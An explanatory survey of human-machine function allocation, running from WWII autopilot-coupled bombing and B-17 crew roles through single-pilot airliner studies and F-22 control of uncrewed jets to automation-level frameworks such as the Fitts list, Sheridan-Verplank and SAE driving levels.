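American bombing was erratic before automatic steering worked reliably in combat. *AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of an American air war plan of 1942, reports average errors of 390 to 2,890 feet for bombs dropped over occupied Europe from 20,000 to 24,000 feet. The planners noted that the bombardiers had had little chance to practise and expected their accuracy to improve, so a later improvement may not be due to the autopilot alone.

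The coupled autopilot was disappointing in its first combat trials. The Eighth Air Force, which flew the American bombers based in England, began to use it successfully only in March 1943, after modifications. The most striking result came on 18 March, when one unit, the 305th Group, placed an estimated 76% of its bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point at a submarine yard in Vegesack, northern Germany. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, a group could consider 20% above average at the start of that year.

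The 76% figure reflects how tightly the group flew as well as how well the leader's equipment worked. The American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 45* records that 97 bombers attacked that day, and that the 305th had sent 18 aircraft. The others in the group dropped on a signal from their leader, whose bombardier had used the automatic pilot, so the figure came from one bombardier's aim on one run. The official history says the result was "not attributable entirely" to the new equipment, though the result did much to overcome prejudice against the equipment.

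Other things changed in the same months. Also in March 1943, the Eighth Air Force's operational researchers recommended that whole groups drop on the leader instead of letting each bombardier judge the range, and this became the usual method. Commanders could then put their best bombardiers in the lead aircraft, and Hansell told the Assistant Chief of Staff, Intelligence that this greatly improved the pattern of bombs. The surviving crews were also gaining experience. By March and April, groups commonly put 30–40% of their bombs within 1,000 feet, and at Bremen one group put 60% within that distance despite haze, heavy flak and fierce fighter attacks.

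Dropping on the leader also meant that one failure in the lead aircraft, such as a malfunctioning bombsight, could make the whole group miss. At Rouen on 8 March, German fighters shot down the lead bombardier just before the target, and the rest of the unit scattered its bombs as far as ten to fifteen miles away. In more than a third of cases during the first five months of 1943, a unit's bombs were centred over 3,000 feet from where they should have fallen. An autopilot could remove small steering errors, but it could not prevent most of these large misses, which came from poor visibility, enemy attack, faulty equipment and crews' mistakes.

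Later in 1943 the share of bombs within 1,000 feet rose from 24% to 40%. Formation tactics had also changed by then, so this comparison does not isolate the autopilot's effect either. The level of accuracy is also uncertain. Air Force Magazine (2008) gives an average error of 1,200 feet for 1943 and puts only 16% of bombs within 1,000 feet. The figures may differ partly because the official history's percentages for early 1943 cover only bombs that could be identified in reconnaissance photographs. A bomb that fell miles away was less likely to appear in one.

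Bombing accuracy improved over the longer term, for a mix of reasons. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis*, which describes the analysts' work to improve bombing, reports that the share of bombs landing within 1,000 feet of the aiming point rose from less than 15% in October 1942 to more than 60% in October 1944. Results could still differ widely on a single day. *Execution and Evaluation*, a chapter of Hansell's memoir, reports that on 11 January 1944 the bombers attacking Oschersleben put 51% of their bombs inside the circle, while two groups at Brunswick achieved 73% and 74%.

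These combat figures don't show how much the coupling contributed, because none comes from a comparison in which the same crews flew the same formation, sometimes with the autopilot steering and sometimes with a pilot following the needle. The Navy's tests are better evidence that automatic steering helped, although the aircraft were not under fire. The Eighth Air Force later installed the equipment in the lead aircraft of most formations despite occasional failures, which also suggests that it helped. The coupling probably improved a well-flown run, but nobody measured by how much in combat.

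O'Mara argues that the crews' early experience changed the meaning of "precision" so that it described the bombing system as a whole. The Norden had been designed to let one bombardier place one aircraft's bombs, but by mid-1943 the air force was scoring the pattern dropped by some 18 to 21 aircraft, most of whose bombardiers had not aimed.

Accurate bombing did not guarantee damage, either. After the Vegesack raid, photographic interpreters thought that seven of the fifteen unfinished submarines were severely damaged. German records later showed that fragments had made only a few holes in them. Most of the bombs that hit the slipways had broken open or buried themselves before exploding, and the yard's production was almost back to normal within six weeks.

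### Later sights that steer or fire

The Apollo lunar module divided the work of landing on the Moon in a similar way. During the approach, a computer steered the craft towards a landing site and displayed an angle, which one astronaut read aloud. The commander found the mark for that angle on a window scale called the landing point designator. The craft was heading for the ground he saw behind that mark. If the site looked unsuitable, he shifted the target in small steps with a hand controller, and the computer calculated and flew a new path.

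The astronaut aimed while the computer calculated and steered, as on a bomb run with the Norden and the C-1. But the Apollo computer already had a target, so the commander only had to correct it. The commander could also tell from the scale when to stop relying on automatic steering. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong saw that the computer was steering toward a boulder field beside a crater. He took over the steering and flew beyond the boulder field, while the computer kept helping to control the rate of descent.

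In the early 1980s the US Air Force tested an F-15 fighter with its gunsight coupled to its flight controls, in a programme called Integrated Flight/Fire Control. Aiming a fixed gun, like aiming an unguided bomb, means pointing the aircraft. The pilot brought the target close to the aiming mark, and the system corrected the small remaining error by moving the control surfaces. The pilot kept flying throughout and decided when to fire. The pilot and the system therefore shared control, whereas a bomber pilot had handed over the steering for the bombing run.

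The programme also applied the idea to bombing. Its computer was fast enough to keep recalculating the release point while the aircraft turned, so the pilot did not have to fly straight and level towards the target. Wartime bombers had needed a long, steady approach, which left them exposed, because their sights used simpler calculations.

Some rifle sights time the shot automatically but leave the shooter to point the rifle. TrackingPoint, an American company, began selling one in 2013. The shooter marks a target through the scope, and a computer calculates where the rifle must point, allowing for the range and the bullet's drop. The shooter then holds the trigger back and moves the rifle towards the mark, and the rifle fires when the aim matches the computer's calculation. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes a sight called SMASH that works similarly and can be used against small drones.

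These sights address an old problem in marksmanship. The muzzle wanders, so the shooter has to pull the trigger as it crosses the target. With these sights, pulling the trigger gives the computer permission to fire, and the computer fires when the muzzle crosses the target, much as the Norden released its bombs at the release angle. The shooter can withdraw permission by letting go of the trigger before the rifle fires.

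## How a crew shares the work with its machines

A B-17 usually carried ten people. The pilot, copilot, navigator and bombardier were officers, and the other six, mostly gunners, were enlisted men. The pilot, navigator and bombardier did most of the mental work of getting bombs to a target, and each used instruments that did part of that work.

| Crew member | What they perceived | What their instruments worked out | What they passed on |
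|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Landmarks, radio signals, stars, compass and airspeed readings | A circular slide rule gave the wind's effect on course and speed | Headings and times to the pilot, the wind to the bombardier |
| Pilot | The flight instruments and the neighbouring aircraft | The autopilot found the control movements that kept the aircraft level and on its heading | A steady aircraft at the chosen height and airspeed, to the bombardier |
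| Bombardier | The target, through the telescope | The bombsight found the course and the moment of release | Course corrections to the autopilot, and a visible signal to other aircraft |

### From navigator to pilot to bombardier

The navigator's main problem was the wind. Suppose the route runs due east, the bomber's airspeed is 200 mph and a 40 mph wind blows from the north. If the pilot steers due east, the aircraft is 40 miles south of its route after an hour. To stay on the route, the pilot has to point the nose north of east by an angle whose sine is 40/200, which is about 11.5 degrees. The speed over the ground is then

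√(200² − 40²) ≈ 196 mph

The navigator first had to find the wind by comparing the aircraft's actual position with the position it would have reached in still air. The navigator did the trigonometry with a slide rule and gave the pilot only a heading to steer and a time to turn. During this part of the flight, the pilot had physical control, while the navigator, working on a chart, had much of the cognitive control.

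The bombardier used the navigator's estimate of the wind to make rough bombsight settings before the target came into view, which left less to correct during a run of three or four minutes. The navigator's mistakes could also mislead the bombardier, who would search for the target in the wrong place if the navigator led the aircraft to the wrong starting point. The two worked together in the nose and could check landmarks against the map. The pilot sat above and behind them and depended on the intercom.

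### The quarrel over the steering

When a needle linked the bombardier to the pilot, the pilot flew the aircraft on the bombardier's advice. The coupled autopilot let the bombardier's corrections steer the aircraft directly, so pilots had to sit under fire with their hands off the controls while another officer steered. Many bombardiers had failed pilot training, which probably made this harder to accept.

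Pilots also had practical objections. The equipment had performed badly in its first combat trials. The pilot of a lead aircraft had to think about the formation behind, and a bombardier looking through a telescope could not see how a sharp turn affected the other bombers.

The geometry of a turn shows why this mattered. An aircraft flying at speed V and banked at an angle φ turns in a circle of radius

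R = V²/(g tan φ)

A lead bomber flying at 300 feet per second and banking at 10 degrees turns with a radius of about 15,900 feet. A bomber 600 feet to the outside has to cover a larger circle in the same time, so it must fly about 4%, or 8 mph, faster than the leader. If the leader banks at 30 degrees, the radius shrinks to about 4,800 feet and the outside bomber must fly about 25 mph faster than the leader. A loaded bomber at high altitude had little speed to spare, and one that fell behind lost the protection of the other aircraft's guns.

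This was a better reason to make gentle corrections than to steer by hand, since a pilot chasing the needle could also turn too sharply. A bombardier who had a good heading from the navigator needed only gentle corrections.

In November 1942 Curtis LeMay, who led the 305th Group, ordered his pilots to stop dodging anti-aircraft fire during the bombing run. Because they already had to fly straight, they gave up less discretion by using the autopilot. The 305th's success at Vegesack the following March won over some doubters, and commanders overrode the rest by requiring lead pilots to use the equipment. Commanders also chose the lead crews, so pilots who wanted to lead had good reason to comply.

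Under the wartime manual for B-17 pilots, the bombardier was in absolute command during the bombing run. His authority covered only the bombing and ended once the bombs had dropped. The pilot remained responsible for the aircraft and everyone in it throughout, and would have had to decide what to do about a burning engine. The manual can therefore be reconciled with O'Mara's finding that the pilot's command settled the conflict.

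The pilot's position resembled the responsibility without authority that Hancock studied in the simulator, except that the pilot could take the authority back with the switch on the control wheel. But disconnecting the autopilot at the wrong moment would spoil the aim of the whole formation.

### From bombardier to togglier

Soon after bombardiers gained control of steering, most of them lost the job of aiming. Groups began dropping their bombs on the leader's signal, so the job in the other aircraft was to watch the lead bomber and flip a switch when its bombs fell. It no longer required someone who could level a gyroscope or track a target. Crews called the person who did it a "togglier", after the toggle switch. Toggliers were often enlisted gunners with some extra training, and many of their aircraft flew without a Norden bombsight.

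Commanders, rather than any new machine, had made these bombardiers unnecessary by reducing the number of aircraft that used the bombsight and autopilot. Both devices worked as before. A few highly trained lead crews kept the full division of work between navigator, pilot, bombardier and instruments. A deputy leader also carried a bombardier and a bombsight in case the leader was shot down.

In the bombers that followed a lead aircraft, the three jobs changed by different amounts. The togglier had almost none of the bombardier's cognitive control but still moved the bomb-release switch. The navigator mostly followed the leader's route but had to keep plotting the aircraft's position in case it was damaged, left the formation and had to find its own way home. The pilot's work remained hard because the C-1 autopilot could not measure the distance to the next aircraft, so the pilot had to judge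 it by eye.

### Radio silence and rank

Formations kept radio silence on the way to the target to avoid detection. Leaders used coloured flares, lamps and the movements of their own aircraft to signal when to turn or drop. They could explain little this way, and little information came back from the other aircraft. Navigators in a formation of twenty aircraft could make many independent estimates of its position, but the formation might still act only on the leader's, even if a navigator in a following aircraft had calculated that the leader was off course.

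Inside each bomber the crew could talk freely over the intercom, but they shared one line, so a long report kept the others from speaking. Gunners saw parts of the sky that the pilot could not, and the pilot relied on their short, factual reports. It was harder for an enlisted gunner to tell a senior officer that a decision was wrong.

The officer commanding a formation often flew in the copilot's seat of the lead aircraft, and the copilot moved to the tail to report on the bombers behind. The cockpit then held one commander responsible for the aircraft and another responsible for the formation, though the bombardier might be steering both.

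### Fewer people in the airliner cockpit

After the war, airlines moved much of this work from people to equipment. A 1950s cockpit could hold a captain, copilot, flight engineer, navigator and radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, an article on whether single-pilot airliners will become a reality. Better voice radio let the pilots do the radio operator's job. Equipment that continuously calculated the aircraft's position replaced the navigator.

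The flight engineer was the last specialist to disappear from the airliner cockpit. The engineer sat at a side panel and looked after the engines, fuel, electrical supply, hydraulics and cabin pressure. In airliners of the early 1980s, such as the Boeing 767, computers monitored these systems and displayed a message when something went wrong. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new types safely. Computers took over most of the engineer's monitoring and some of the routine adjustments, while the pilots became responsible for deciding what to do when something failed.

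The two who remain take the roles of "pilot flying" and "pilot monitoring". The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, talks to air traffic control and reads out checklists. Captain and copilot commonly exchange these roles from one flight to the next. The captain stays in command even when the copilot is flying, so command and flying can be separate, as they were on the B-17's bombing run.

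### What the second pilot does in the cruise

On a long flight, the autopilot flies for hours at a time while neither pilot touches the controls, which can make the second pilot seem unnecessary. Forbes BiH reports that Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to review whether commercial flights could operate with one pilot. The manufacturers' later proposal covered only the cruise, when one pilot would fly while the other slept. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported in 2023 that this could let some long flights carry two pilots instead of three or four, perhaps from 2027.

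According to EASA, European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. The agency therefore commissioned a study of whether cruising with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as cruising with two. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody could currently show that it was as safe.

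Much of their evidence concerns work that a second pilot does without any visible action, such as noticing that the first pilot is unwell. In a 1971 experiment in which pilots simulated a subtle incapacitation, their colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. A colleague can spot closing eyes, sweating or a strange remark, and can ask a question. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of impairment. Software that looks for illogical control inputs has little data to analyse during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, but that is much slower than a second pilot's 90-second average, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

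Everyday needs such as sleep and using the toilet add to the danger from rare medical emergencies. In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The lone pilot has no one to talk to and has to stay strapped in because of the risk of sudden turbulence. Toilet visits are a problem because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, and the single-pilot periods in the experiments lasted two and a half hours.

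The second pilot also catches mistakes. During one simulated failure, the pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport to divert to. The pilots found the error only when the other one returned and they worked through the decision together. A computer can check predictable tasks, such as entering a number within the allowed range. Rutten and colleagues judged that current technology could not check every decision, and a pilot who checks their own work may repeat the error.

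A sleeping pilot is a poor backup in an emergency. Earlier research found that grogginess after waking, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask.

The simulator results were less alarming on this point. Crews who had to end the rest period early handled an engine fire as well as other crews, although the resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. But that pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part. In the other experiment, a newly woken pilot was supposed to wait before helping. This rule was sensible in principle, but it required a trained pilot to sit still during an emergency, and most participants found it hard to follow.

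Manufacturers can fairly object that the researchers assessed a cockpit that nobody proposes to use. The companies planned new systems to monitor the pilot and reduce the workload, but did not give the researchers enough detail to evaluate them. The result therefore does not rule out single-pilot cruising in a redesigned cockpit, but the designers would have to show that their systems can replace the second pilot's watching and checking as well as the manual work.

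The expected savings are also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues, who assumed that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, expected no economic benefit. Airlines would save on crews only if regulators also let the pilots work longer flights.

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, January 2025) reported that the agency had moved its decision back from 2027. After the study, EASA said that new cockpit technology must first be shown to benefit normal two-pilot flying. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists the research as complete and the rulemaking as on hold. The rulemaking task's new title refers to "smart cockpits" instead of smaller crews.

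National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* reports that in September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration moved to stop letting one pilot fly certain business jets designed for two. Flown by one pilot, these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of similar jets approved for a single pilot. Because both groups were flown by one pilot, the comparison does not measure what a second pilot adds, but it suggests that cockpit design and pilot training matter a great deal when someone flies alone. The agency also found that some examiners had checked pilots improperly and falsified records.

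### One pilot directing another aircraft

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots, who have long flown alone, to direct uncrewed aircraft as well. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave orders in flight to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by the American company Anduril. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot acted as a "quarterback", giving high-level directives. Software aboard the YFQ-44A interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

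This is supervisory control, and it divides the work differently from a bomber formation. The B-17 leader signaled the other crews when to release their bombs, and a pilot flew each aircraft. The F-22 pilot stated what the second aircraft should achieve, and that aircraft's software planned and carried out its movements. The pilot kept command but gave up physical control and part of the cognitive control of the second aircraft.

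It is unclear how much of the work the machine did itself. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or any details of the software. An order to patrol an area leaves far more to the machine than an order to turn to a new heading, but the published accounts do not quote any of the orders.

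The pilot's workload is another difficulty. In an earlier test, in October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed another uncrewed jet, the MQ-20 Avenger, from a tablet in the cockpit, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air* reports that an executive at General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. For a test in February 2026, the companies replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22 itself and a new pilot interface.

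A better interface makes it easier to give orders, but the pilot still has to notice when an order has gone wrong. The October 2026 flight involved one uncrewed aircraft, and the Air Force plans to have 500 ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 eventually. The F-22 has only one seat, so there is no second pilot to monitor the uncrewed aircraft.

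## Rules for deciding which tasks go to the machine

Designers of wartime bombers decided case by case which work to give to a machine and which to a person. Since 1951, researchers have looked for general rules for this problem, which they call function allocation.

### The Fitts list

In 1951 ten American researchers led by the psychologist Paul Fitts wrote a report on dividing the work of air navigation and traffic control between people and machines. It included a list of eleven abilities, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce. In slightly simplified form it reads:

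| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
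| Inductive reasoning, from examples to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

To use the list, a designer breaks a job into functions, works out which ability each one needs, and assigns each function to the person or machine that is better at it. On a bomber, the autopilot would make the constant small corrections to the ailerons, and the bombardier would recognise the target.

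Many later users of Fitts's list ignored the caveats his group had attached to it. The group wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and that cost, training and maintaining skills might also matter. In 1962 Fitts called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list, which sets out what people and machines each do better, as a description of what designers tend to automate rather than as instructions. They argue that it captures the main pattern, which is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better. The individual entries have become less accurate. The list credits people with being better at inductive reasoning and at recognising patterns, but machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, and by 2011 computers could already beat people at recognising faces in some conditions. As machines surpass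 people in more abilities, the list becomes less useful to designers, because superior ability is the only reason it offers for keeping a person.

### Ten levels between person and machine

The list treats each function as belonging either to a person or to a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed something finer for robots that people direct from the surface. Their original table of levels ran to three pages. The usual short version is:

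| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
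| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The lever on the Norden bombsight corresponds roughly to level 5, because the sight released the bombs only if the bombardier had consented.

A designer can use the scale to see the possible arrangements for a task, but not to choose between them. Sheridan and Verplank did observe, however, that designers mostly automate predictable tasks and leave unpredictable ones to people. The scale also combines different things in a single number, since the computer begins to act between levels 4 and 5, whereas levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out.

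### A separate level for each job

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set a level separately for gathering information, interpreting it, deciding and acting. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Identify which of the four jobs the machine could do.
2. Choose a provisional level for each, from fully manual to fully automatic.
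3. Estimate the effect on the people involved: their workload, their awareness of the situation, their complacency and their skills. Change the levels if the effect is bad.
4. Consider how reliable the automation is and what a wrong decision or action would cost, then adjust the levels again.

A system can have a different level of automation for each job it does. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its automation is relatively high for gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action, but low for carrying out the action, which a person controls.

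They recommend high automation for gathering and interpreting information, but only moderate automation for risky decisions unless the machine is perfectly reliable. They describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that supports this advice. Participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of a computer aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Other versions ranked the pairings, gave the top three or recommended the best.

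Recommendations improved accuracy more than plain information did when the aid was right. But when the aid was wrong, every kind of recommendation sharply reduced accuracy, while plain information did not. Accuracy fell more with an aid that was right 80% of the time than with one that was right 60% of the time, probably because people had more reason to follow the better one. Correct recommendations also saved time, however, so a designer who offers only information gives up some speed.

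### The SAE driving levels

SAE International, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards, published a scale of car automation in 2014. It rates a car by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who deals with a failure.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Dealing with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
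| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in certain conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in certain conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

At SAE levels 4 and 5, the driver no longer has to be ready to take control at all times (Papadimitriou, 2020). The SAE scale classifies designs and is most useful for making clear what a driver still has to do, but it does not help an engineer choose a design.

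### A profile for lane keeping and automatic braking

Suppose a car has one aid that steers it back when it drifts towards the lane markings and another that brakes when a collision is close. A designer using the 2000 method might start with high automation for gathering and interpreting information, since cameras and radar can measure the road continuously, and let the driver decide and act after a warning.

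Simple arithmetic rules this out for braking. Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stationary car 30 metres ahead, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres

If the car brakes at once, it stops with 5 metres to spare. If the driver takes one second to respond to a warning, the car travels 20 metres before braking and hits the other car at about 35 mph. The designer therefore has the machine decide when to brake as well as apply the brakes.

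Automatic braking should have little effect on the driver's skills, because the driver still does all the ordinary braking. But braking for no reason could cause a rear-end crash, so designers make the system wait until a collision is imminent.

Lane keeping should be less automated. A driver who got used to constant corrections might stop watching the lane, and cameras can misread the markings. The designer limits the motor's force so the driver can overpower it, and switches the correction off while the driver is indicating.

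| Job | Lane keeping | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: a camera records the markings | High: radar and a camera track the car ahead |
| Interpreting | High: software predicts when the car will cross the line | High: software calculates the time to collision |
| Deciding | Medium: a program chooses the correction, but the driver can prevent it by indicating | High: a program chooses when to brake |
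| Acting | Medium: a motor turns the wheel with limited force | High: the brakes work without the driver's foot |

A car whose only aids are emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance is at SAE level 0. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that the 2016 version of the standard excludes both. SAE counts only sustained control, and these aids act for a moment at a time. The label correctly indicates that the driver is driving, but only the profile shows that the machine does all four jobs in an emergency.

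### Three objections and the replies

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in the Fitts list were correct but thought it was a mistake to compare people with machines, because a designer has to describe the person's work in a machine's terms. Once that description is exact, an engineer can build a machine to match it, and the person becomes unnecessary. Jordan thought designers should treat people and machines as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

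De Winter and Dodou reply to Jordan that Fitts's list includes human abilities, such as judgment, that Fitts's group did not try to describe mechanically. This reply is weaker now that engineers can train a machine on examples of a skill that nobody has described exactly. De Winter and Dodou also argue that Jordan's idea of complementarity does not tell a designer whether to automate a given function, which is still a difficulty for his position.

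In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to include the hardest cases. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. This can demand more skill than the old job, yet the operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Hancock adds that people are rather bad at prolonged monitoring, which is often what they have left to do once a task is automated.

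Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice in a simulator. Simulators have limits, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. De Winter and Dodou point out that Fitts's group gave similar warnings in 1951. The group wrote that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand, and urged caution about assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over if it broke down. But the group's list leaves these problems out, so the warnings don't help a designer who uses only the list.

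Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) objected to the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one function while the rest of the work stays the same. Critics call this the substitution myth. A lane-keeping aid, for example, gives the driver the new task of checking whether its camera has found the lane markings. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work well together instead of which tasks each should do.

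Gavan Lintern replied that researchers who want to work with engineers cannot seriously stop asking who does what. Sheridan noted that nobody had yet defined cooperation with a machine in terms people could use. Both are right that designers have to assign functions somehow, but Dekker and Woods's point still matters because each assignment rests on a prediction about how people will work afterwards. Designers need to test that prediction with the people who will do the work.

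### What more automation does to performance

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested some of these predictions with a meta-analysis, combining the results of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did the same job at a higher level or extended to a later job, for example deciding as well as interpreting.

In each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if the result always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no overall tendency.

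| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues compare this to a tree that falls further the taller it is. The finding on workload is less certain, because workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes mixed findings from earlier studies of drivers.

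The trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure was sharpest where the automation went from interpreting information to deciding. In the six experiments that compared these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance. It was −0.90 for performance after a failure, but only two of the six measured that. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that improved routine performance without any drawback. They advise keeping people involved in deciding and acting wherever recovery from a failure is a serious concern.

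A middle level of automation is not always a sensible compromise. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that performance was worse when people and a computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the meta-analysis applies to skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, which put licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, the operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, but their routine performance and workload did not change.

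These results are a good reason not to apply the averages to experts. They are weaker evidence that experts avoid the trade-off, because only one of the four earlier experiments measured performance after a failure. That experiment, with air traffic controllers, found no effect.

Several airlines taught pilots a strict ladder of automation levels and later dropped it, according to Jamieson and Skraaning. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which do not form a single ladder. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the levels approach and argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer some doubts about its use in design.

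### Changing the division during the task

The schemes described so far usually fix the division of work in advance, whereas adaptive automation changes it during the task. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list five ways to trigger a change: a critical event such as an attack, a drop in the operator's performance, a physical sign such as a change in heart rate, a prediction from a model of the operator, or a combination of these.

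Hilburn and colleagues studied military air traffic controllers who had a computer aid for planning aircraft descents. Judging by pupil and heart-rate measurements, the controllers' workload was lower when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time.

In a later experiment, one person supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground robot while answering messages and watching a map for changes. A program could take over identifying targets. In one condition it never took over, in another it started at a fixed point, and in the adaptive condition it started only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. People noticed the most changes with adaptive automation and the fewest without automation. Both kinds of automation reduced their workload.

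Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that a system that reassigns tasks on its own might seem unpredictable to operators. Measuring the operator's performance can also take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which is too long for a driver who is about to crash. An alternative, called adaptable automation, lets the operator choose when to hand over a task, but making that choice adds work at what may be a busy moment.

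### Choosing a level by calculation

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, propose a way to calculate how much automation a system needs. They define each level by the actions the automation can take, such as warning the driver, or both warning and braking. Software then searches for a strategy that uses those actions to keep the car safe whatever a modelled driver does. If there is none, the designer typically gives the automation more actions and repeats the search.

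They tried the method on a car following another along a single lane. To get a driver model simple enough to analyse, they started with an existing program that simulates how a driver perceives, decides and reacts. A learning algorithm fed the program sequences of inputs and recorded its responses. Each input was one of four ranges of headway, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the follower's speed. The resulting model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each input in each state.

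Next they combined this model with models of the two cars, sensor error and the automation, and treated the whole as a game. The automation wins if the following car never reaches the position of the car ahead before the end of the trip. The software found a winning strategy with three modes:

- While there is no hazard, the driver's choice of acceleration stands.
- If the risk is low, the automation prompts the driver to check the gap again.
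- If the risk is high, the automation overrides the driver and brakes.

The strategy measures risk by headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed, and by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. If a car at 20 metres per second is 30 metres behind one at 15, its headway is 30/20 = 1.5 seconds and its time to collision is 30/5 = 6 seconds. Hajnorouzi and colleagues give 1.5 and 2 seconds as example limits.

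The guarantee covers only drivers who behave like the 13-state model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested no human drivers and had not yet applied the full procedure for correcting the model when it misses something the more detailed simulated driver does. The calculation also omits the long-term harm that Bainbridge described. A strategy could win every game while the driver slowly lost the skill and attention needed for situations the model leaves out.

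## Mixing human and machine inputs on the same controls

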